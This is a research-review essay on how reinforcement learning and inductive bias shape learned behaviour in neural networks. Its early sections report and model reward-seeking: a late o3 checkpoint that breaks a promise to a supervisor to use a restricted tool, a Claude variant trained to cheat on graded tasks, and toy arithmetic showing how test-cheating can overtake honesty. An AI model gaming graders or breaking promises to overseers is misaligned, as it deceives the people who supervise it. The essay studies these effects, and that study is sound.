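Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, often with an automated *grader* that scores each answer, for example by running tests on code. Whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, the rules "do what the grader rewards" and "do what the developer intends" lead to the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it expects the grader to reward.

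More varied training data may not distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that follows the developer's intentions. In CoinRun, a designer can distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that runs to the end of the level by moving the coin, because the second agent then loses points. But when a grader determines the reward, a reward-seeking model that predicts the grader correctly never earns less than a model that follows the developer's intentions, and it earns more if the grader makes a mistake.

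Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models had learned about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards a feature *f* of computer code while users prefer its opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

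grader gap = rate of *f* (grader wants *f*, users do not) − rate of *f* (users want *f*, grader does not)

If the copies use the feature in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always sided with users would have a negative gap.

The documents need to describe someone whose preferences conflict with the grader's. If they described only the grader's preferences, a model might infer that users want the same thing and adopt the feature for their sake. In early experiments, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership would endorse EU law, and used that style. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test.

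#### One training run, early and late

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to *checkpoints*, versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests and three neutral choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

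A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
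|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it was trained on the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by the same team, describes a second test, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports, and finds a similar change over training.

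To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. The grader gap also rose from 33 to 86 points in a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests.

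These results are good evidence that the late checkpoint's behaviour depended on what it had learned about the grader. The trend across checkpoints is weaker evidence that the model's motives changed. Later checkpoints might just make better use of the documents, which would widen a grader gap that already existed. The comparisons without the grader do not fully rule this out, because a gap near zero would stay near zero even if the model used the documents better. The trend also comes from one run, and its strength varied between tests.

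A model trained to please a grader may do so only on graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on environments that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It complied when the prompt said that its answer would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. In this account, the training changed how the model behaved when grading was signalled, while training on insecure code had changed behaviour much more broadly.

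### Why a general strategy might spread

Reward-seeking could spread in the same way as any habit that goes along with success. Suppose 10% of a model's answers have some habit, and these succeed 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If training reweights answers in proportion to their success, the habit's share rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 15%

even if the grader never checks for the habit. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this effect *trait hitchhiking*. They describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait goes together with reproductive success. For language models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, their estimates closely matched the measured changes. Van der Weij and colleagues propose a related framework,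 *Trait Selection Decomposition*, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, and they tested it on several training pipelines and models.

The effect of training a model in many environments at once depends on how much the model carries over from one to another. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model that classifies each attempt at a task as reward-seeking or not. In this toy model, both kinds of attempt can improve with practice, and both habits and skills can transfer between environments.

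A simplified example shows how diversity can change the outcome. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks, succeeds 60% of the time in every environment. Each environment also has its own local skill, whose success rate rises steadily from 50% to 60% over 20 rounds of practice. The general strategy starts with log odds of −6 relative to the local skill, so the model initially uses it in about 0.25% of attempts. Each round raises these log odds by the general strategy's success rate minus the local skill's.

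In one environment, the difference averages 0.05 over the first 20 rounds and then disappears. The log odds rise by 20 × 0.05 = 1, to −5, and the model uses the general strategy in only 0.7% of attempts, however long training continues. Now suppose the same 200 rounds are split across ten environments, 20 in each, and every change in the log odds carries over to all of them. All ten environments reinforce the general strategy, while each local skill helps only in its own. Each environment adds 1, so the log odds reach −6 + 10 = 4, and the model uses the general strategy in more than 98% of attempts.

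The result depends heavily on how much of each change transfers to the other environments. If only a tenth transferred, the log odds in each environment would rise by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the general strategy would still account for less than 2% of attempts.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from simulations with varied environments. With enough diversity, reward-seeking can prevail even if it is unlikely at the start, though the less likely it is, the more environments this takes. This assumes that reward-seeking brings a higher success rate on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The post calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic, including that skill gained in attempts without reward-seeking does not carry over to attempts with it. The argument also applies to any widely useful strategy. One reader gave the example of arithmetic, which also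 generalises well but is not reward-seeking.

The o3 results fit this prediction but do not directly test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run rather than runs that differ only in the number of environments. In grammar learning, researchers varied the data themselves and found that more varied data made networks settle on a general rule.

### Strategies that are never tried

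Reinforcement learning has a source of bias that ordinary supervised training lacks. In supervised training, every labelled example affects the loss, even if the network gives the correct answer almost no probability. A reinforcement learning agent learns only from the actions it takes, so rewards cannot strengthen a strategy it never tries. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point about motivations as well as actions.

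The research group Geodesic illustrates the effect with a toy model. Each action *i* has a score that determines its probability *p*ᵢ, and training changes the score in proportion to

*p*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

where *r*ᵢ is the action's reward and *r̄* is the average reward. Suppose strategies A and B both earn 1, failure earns 0, and the model uses A 20% of the time and B 10%. The average reward is 0.3, so A's score rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and B's by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Although the two are equally good, A gains more simply because the model already uses it more often, and its lead keeps growing.

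In practice, training estimates this update from a limited number of attempts. A strategy with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in fewer than 1% of batches of eight attempts. Even if A and B start out equally likely, one may appear more often by chance and then become more likely than the other, so runs from the same starting point can end with different strategies.

A and B could also be two motives for the same behaviour, such as wanting to help the user and wanting a high score. Geodesic simulated three runs that started with different mixtures of two such motives. All three runs had the same success rate during training, but only the one that began with more of the intended motive behaved well in new situations.

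The starting point matters less when the rewards differ. Suppose an honest strategy earns 0.8 on average because some tasks are too hard, while cheating always earns 1. A model that rarely cheats at first will learn the honest strategy, but once it is honest 95% of the time and cheats the other 5%, the average reward is 0.81. The update is 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095 for cheating and 0.95 × (−0.01) = −0.0095 for honesty. With exact updates, the model always ends up cheating, and a good starting point only delays this. With sampled updates, a few early cheats can make it happen sooner.

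Geodesic presents these models as illustrations, not as evidence about language models. But *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result in trained networks, where reinforcement learning selected among strategies present in the pretraining data and could use different strategies for different problems. Choosing the right strategy sometimes contributed more to the gains than getting better at one.

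### From simple policies to complex ones

An agent's preference can also change during training. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, predict the order of such changes using singular learning theory. They compare *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions, by *regret*, the gap between the best possible average reward and the one a policy earns. For an idealised Bayesian learner, the favoured policy is roughly the one with the smallest

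*n* × regret + *λ* ln *n*

where *n* is the number of episodes and *λ*, the *local learning coefficient*, measures complexity. A policy has a low *λ* if many nearby weight settings perform almost as well.

For example, suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.10 and a *λ* of 5, and a complex one has a regret of 0.02 and a *λ* of 20. After 100 episodes, the simple policy has the lower total, at 33 compared with 94. By 2,000 episodes, the complex policy has the lower total, at 192 compared with 238. The theory therefore predicts sudden switches from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

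Elliott and colleagues observed such stages in an agent that had to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the third stage. At each change of stage, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose.

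The experiment supports the predicted order in one small environment, but how closely ordinary training follows the Bayesian ideal is still unknown. Most episodes placed the cheese at random, so the rewards eventually favoured going straight to it. An agent stopped in the second stage would have resembled the CoinRun agents, pursuing a location instead of the object. If the cheese had always been in the corner, heading there would have earned the full reward, and the rewards would not have pushed the agent on to the third stage.

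## Does the learned rule come from the data or from the architecture?

Changing where the cheese is placed during training changes what an agent learns, and changing the agent's architecture can too. To find out which matters in a particular case, an experimenter can vary the data and the network one at a time and check which change alters the learned rule.

The learned rule sometimes comes from both. Lelle's Qwen and Llama models learned different triggers from the same examples, while a single architecture, ResNet-50, relied on texture or shape depending on its training images. With English questions, changing either the training objective or the copied statements could change the rule. Often, the rule can't be divided into a share from the data and a share from the architecture.

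### Why the credit may not divide

Suppose that two networks learn from red circles labelled A and blue squares labelled B. Network 1 favours colour and network 2 favours shape. A second training set adds blue circles labelled A and red squares labelled B, so that only the shape rule fits. The table gives the share of new red squares that each network would classify by shape:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
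|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous data | 0% | 100% |
| Data that fit only the shape rule | 100% | 100% |

From the top left to the bottom right, the score rises by 100 points. If we change the data first, the whole rise comes with the data, and changing the network afterwards adds nothing. If we change the network first, the whole rise comes with the network. Statisticians call this an *interaction*: the effect of one change depends on whether the other has already happened. Shares make sense only without an interaction, when

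score = starting score + effect of the data + effect of the network

and each effect is the same whatever the other setting.

Changing one thing at a time can therefore mislead. Either change alone alters the learned rule if the experiment starts from the top left, but has no effect if it starts from the bottom right. A *factorial* experiment, which tries every combination, reveals this interaction. Its results still depend on which settings it includes, so comparing two similar architectures on two very different datasets will make the data look more important.

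Some experiments go further and vary only one part of the network's side, such as the starting weights or the optimiser.

### Starting weights that suit the task

Bencomo and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, asked whether good starting weights can make up for an unsuitable architecture. They used *meta-learning*, which chooses starting weights by practising on many related tasks. An inner loop trains the network on a few examples of one task. An outer loop then adjusts the starting weights so that the next round of training will work better on new examples. In symbols, it looks for the starting weights *θ*₀ that minimise

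Σ over tasks of the test loss after training from *θ*₀

The architecture stays the same throughout. Bencomo and colleagues trained 430 models with four architectures on three kinds of task. One was Omniglot, in which a network has to recognise handwritten characters from very few examples. Two of the architectures scored as follows, where 1 is perfect:

| Starting weights | Convolutional network | Transformer |
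|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.736 | 0.119 |
| Meta-learned | 0.949 | 0.896 |

The convolutional network led the transformer by 0.617 with random weights, but by only 0.053 with meta-learned weights. Because of this large interaction, the architecture's share of the credit depends heavily on whether the architecture or the weights are changed first. The full rise, from a transformer with random weights to a convolutional network with meta-learned ones, is 0.830. The architecture accounts for 74% of that rise if it is changed first and 6% if it is changed second.

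Some differences between architectures remained, both in modular (clock-style) arithmetic and on Omniglot, where LSTMs still lagged behind. All four architectures did badly on problems very different from their training tasks, so the starting weights carried a bias suited to those tasks rather than a general ability to learn.

These results show that different starting weights can largely override an architecture's usual bias. They don't rule out data as a source of bias, because the meta-learned weights come from training on other tasks. The experiment therefore partly replaces a bias built into the architecture with one learned from earlier data. Two networks with similar scores may also have learned different rules, since they could make their mistakes on different characters.

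### Guessing the weights at random

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested what gradient descent contributes by replacing it with *guess and check*, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network fits the training data. This amounts to sampling from the posterior *P*(*f* | *S*), which Mingard, Rees and colleagues had used to predict the complexity of functions that trained networks learn.

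Guessing weights until a network fits the training images is extremely slow. If a network labelled images in two classes by coin flips, it would fit 16 images once in 65,536 attempts and 32 images once in about 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. Their small convolutional network, LeNet, had more than 10,000 weights. Some settings of these weights fit every training image and misclassify all 10,000 test images. But the networks found by guessing did about as well on new images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with a similar loss.

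According to the *volume hypothesis*, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of weight space than those that do not, so almost any method of finding a fit will probably find one that generalises well. If so, generalisation comes mostly from the architecture and owes little to gradient descent.

#### A fairer comparison

Chiang and colleagues noted that gradient descent would do much better without the restriction to networks with a similar loss. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the near-tie to the starting weights, which Chiang and colleagues had drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

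Weights of this size make a network's outputs large. If the output for the correct label exceeds the other output by 2, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻²) = 0.13. If the difference is 20, the loss is about 0.000000002. So once the network fits its examples, the loss is almost zero and training practically stops. Guess and check does not have this problem, because multiplying all the weights of a layer by the same positive number leaves every classification in these networks unchanged.

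Peleg and Hein compared 2,000 networks trained by gradient descent with 2,000 found by guessing weights, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, gradient descent reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing reached 82.8%. With standard starting weights, which are scaled to the size of each layer, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same. Gradient descent also nearly always improved guessed networks that already fitted the training images. Networks as good as those that gradient descent finds must therefore be uncommon among all the networks that fit.

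Guessing still did far better than the 50% expected by chance. On this task, a random fit avoids most of the errors that random answers would produce, and gradient descent removes most of the rest.

#### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then changed the size of the networks. They attributed an effect of this change to the architecture if it appeared in both guessed and trained networks, and to gradient descent if it appeared only in trained ones.

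| Change | Guess and check | Gradient descent | Peleg and Hein's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | Little change | Better | Bias of gradient descent |
| More layers | Worse | Worse or no better | Bias of the architecture |

The first explanation credits one cause with an effect that depended on both architecture and gradient descent. Widening the layers changes the architecture, and it helped only in combination with gradient descent, which did worse in narrow networks. Even the narrowest network had weight settings that fitted the data and generalised well, and gradient descent found such settings with 400 training examples but not with only a few. To explain the benefit of width, the volume hypothesis would need good solutions to be more common among random fits in wider networks, and the experiment does show that they were not.

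The result for depth is limited to very small training sets. Peleg and Hein do not claim that extra layers are harmful in general.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results about width and depth for the simpler problem of reconstructing a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. Many tables fit these sums, but the true one has low *rank*, which means all its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. The network computes its table by multiplying weight matrices.

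Guess and check gets worse as this network becomes wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. It improves as the network becomes deeper, until it reconstructs the table perfectly. A rough intuition is that each entry in a very wide network is a sum of many random products, so the entries become almost independent, and knowing some combinations of them doesn't help predict the rest. A long product of random matrices tends towards low rank, which the task requires. Gradient descent did well with both wide and deep networks.

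This was the first proof that gradient descent can be necessary for good generalisation. The two theorems make different assumptions about the network, and neither covers ReLUs. The result for depth is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed on images, so the direction of an architecture's effect can depend on the task.

#### With more training data

Guess and check cannot handle training sets of ordinary size, but *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* can use larger sets because it estimates how many networks fit the data. The weights in its networks are all 1 or −1. A random walk flips a few weights at a time and is biased away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The bias needed to visit all combinations equally often shows how common each one is.

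The table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data with the accuracy of gradient descent. It covers a network with 75,958 weights and ten classes of handwritten digits. The last column divides the first method's error rate by the second's:

| Training images | Random fit | Gradient descent | Gap | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points | 1.7 |
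| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points | 2.2 |

The gap shrank with more data in most of the networks tested. The paper concludes that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's influence emerges as the amount of data grows. This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's findings with those of Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang, who used larger training sets and often found typical random fits as good as carefully trained networks.

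But a gap in percentage points tends to shrink whenever both methods approach 100% accuracy. The ratio of random fits' errors to gradient descent's errors rose as the digit data grew. For the same network on pictures of clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. More data therefore seem to reduce the advantage of gradient descent on some tasks, but the digit results depend on whether one compares accuracies or error ratios.

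Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random fits generalise if there are enough data and a much smaller network could explain them. Suppose the small ReLU network has *d* layers of *w* units, and the large one has *D* layers of *W* units. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error of a random fit on *n* examples is then at most about

*w* × *d* × *W* × *D* / *n*

The large network can compute the same function as the small one by using *w* units in each layer and cutting them off from the rest. With *w* = 10, *W* = 1,000 and *D* = 10, this restricts about 10 × 1,000 × 10 = 100,000 weights. The other 9.9 million or so can take almost any value, so a simple function occupies a very large volume of weight space. If *d* is 3, the bound becomes informative only once *n* exceeds about 300,000, still far fewer than the number of weights. For a fixed amount of data, the guarantee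 disappears as *W* grows, so it is consistent with what Alexander and colleagues proved about wide networks.

Random weights alone do not explain good generalisation. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), the result of Chiang and colleagues still holds with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions.

### Changing one curve in the network

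Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, varied the architecture by changing its *activation function*, the curve that turns each unit's sum into its output. They replaced the ReLU with a line through about 50 adjustable points. As in meta-learning, an inner loop trained the network's weights with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve performance on held-out data. Each round began with new random weights, so the finished curve could be used in any later training run.

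They measured a network's complexity by its *total variation*, which is how much the output rises and falls in total as the input moves from one training example to another. Outputs of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 have a total variation of 1, while outputs of 0, 1, 0 and 1 have a total variation of 3.

For classifying images, the learned curves brought little improvement. When the search began from a ReLU, it ended close to the GeLU, a smoother version that engineers already use widely. But ReLUs did worse than the learned curves in several other kinds of task:

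- **Predicting a number.** When the network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned curves clearly helped, and more complex networks were more accurate.
- **Tables of data.** On 16 datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, partly because a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Learned curves closed the gap.
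- **Modular arithmetic.** On addition that wraps around at 27, a network with a learned curve mastered the task about ten times as fast.

A bias towards simple functions therefore suits common image tasks but is a poor match for some others. On photographs of house numbers, networks with equal total variation but different curves reached different accuracies, so the bias also involves more than simplicity.

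The most direct test of the architecture's influence used ambiguous pictures that join a digit to a photograph, like those of Shah and colleagues. A network with ReLUs again relied entirely on the digit. A network trained on the same pictures, but with an activation function tuned for photographs, relied much more on the photograph. Only the activation function had changed, so the preference for digits is not an unavoidable effect of gradient descent.

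Teney and colleagues tuned the curve using held-out pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, so data that fit just one rule did influence the result through the architecture. If training continued for long enough, the network went back to relying mainly on the digits, so the rule it ended up with depended on both the curve and the length of training. The networks were also simple ones without convolution or attention, and other parts of a modern architecture may strengthen or weaken the effect.

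### How many bits of bias a task needs

None of these designs measures how much inductive bias a task requires. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, define this amount as

*I* = −log₂ *P*(test error ≤ *ε*)

where *P* is the probability that a function drawn from some chosen collection does well enough on test data. Usually the collection contains only functions that fit the training data. In the earlier example with four of eight objects in the training set, one of the 16 rules that fit is right about the other four. Finding it takes −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits. If one mistake is acceptable, 5 of the 16 rules will do, and the task needs only 1.7 bits.

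A fifth training example would leave eight rules and reduce the 4 bits to 3, so data can replace bias. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) describes this trade-off for an earlier version of the measure.

Bits might seem to provide the missing shares, because they add up. If *f* is the correct rule and *S* is the training set, the probabilities used for Boolean functions give

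−log₂ *P*(*f*) = −log₂ *P*(*S*) − log₂ *P*(*f* | *S*)

The left side is the total number of bits needed to single out *f*. The first term on the right is the number the data supply, and the second is the number still needed. If all 256 rules are equally likely, four labels supply 4 of the 8 bits. If a network instead computes *f* with probability 1/8 before training and fits the four labels with probability 1/4, the same labels supply 2 of 3 bits. The data's share rises from a half to two-thirds although the data are the same, so the interaction between data and architecture remains.

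Boopathy and colleagues estimated the bits needed for four tasks, starting from two collections of functions. One came from a *kernel method*, which predicts from similarity to the training examples, and the other from trained networks with nine layers:

| Task | Kernel method | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,670 | 327.3 |
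| Characters from one example each (Omniglot) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

Networks need far fewer additional bits than the kernel method on the first three tasks, so just choosing a neural network provides much of the required bias. That choice provides less of it on Omniglot, where the learner has to work out from other characters how examples and labels relate.

The comparison does not separate the effect of the architecture from that of gradient descent, because Boopathy and colleagues obtained their networks by training them. The larger figures also rest on extrapolation. At 327 bits, fewer than one network in 10⁹⁸ would be good enough, and nobody can sample that many. Boopathy and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the errors of their networks and extended it to much lower errors. A small misfit in the observed range could change the result by many bits.

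They measured the bias a task needs in bits, and also calculated how many bits particular models provide relative to the same collection of networks. On photographs of house numbers, the older AlexNet provided 67.5 bits and the newer DenseNet 507.1. But the calculation uses only a model's error rate, so the bits attributed to the architecture include the effect of anything else that lowered the error, such as a better training procedure. Two models with the same error rate also receive the same number of bits, even if one classifies by colour and the other by shape, so the number does not identify which rule a network prefers.

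### Large pretrained models

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and often the experiments are possible only because the networks are so small. It is not feasible, for example, to draw random weights for a large language model until one draw produces sensible text.

Random search works among weights close to those of a pretrained model. *Iterative RandOpt* describes a method that adds random noise to the weights of OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, and keeps the altered versions that do best on a task. The method combines their answers by majority vote, trains a single model to imitate the result, and repeats the process. The final model solved 92.9% of a standard set of school maths problems, more than several common reinforcement learning methods did with the same amount of computation.

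This suggests that good solutions are common around the pretrained weights, so fine-tuning may not need gradients to find them. It is little evidence about whether pretraining could work without gradient descent, because gradient descent produced the weights at the centre of the search. The score also doesn't show whether random search and gradient descent would arrive at the same rule from ambiguous data.

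A factorial experiment on pretrained models would have to repeat the pretraining for every combination. Three architectures, three bodies of text, three optimisers and five seeds make 135 runs, which is feasible for small models but not for the largest. Researchers usually compare existing models, which differ in several respects at once. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data, so they could attribute the different preferences to the starting models. They could not tell from this comparison alone whether the cause was the pretraining text, the architecture or something else about how the two companies had built the models.
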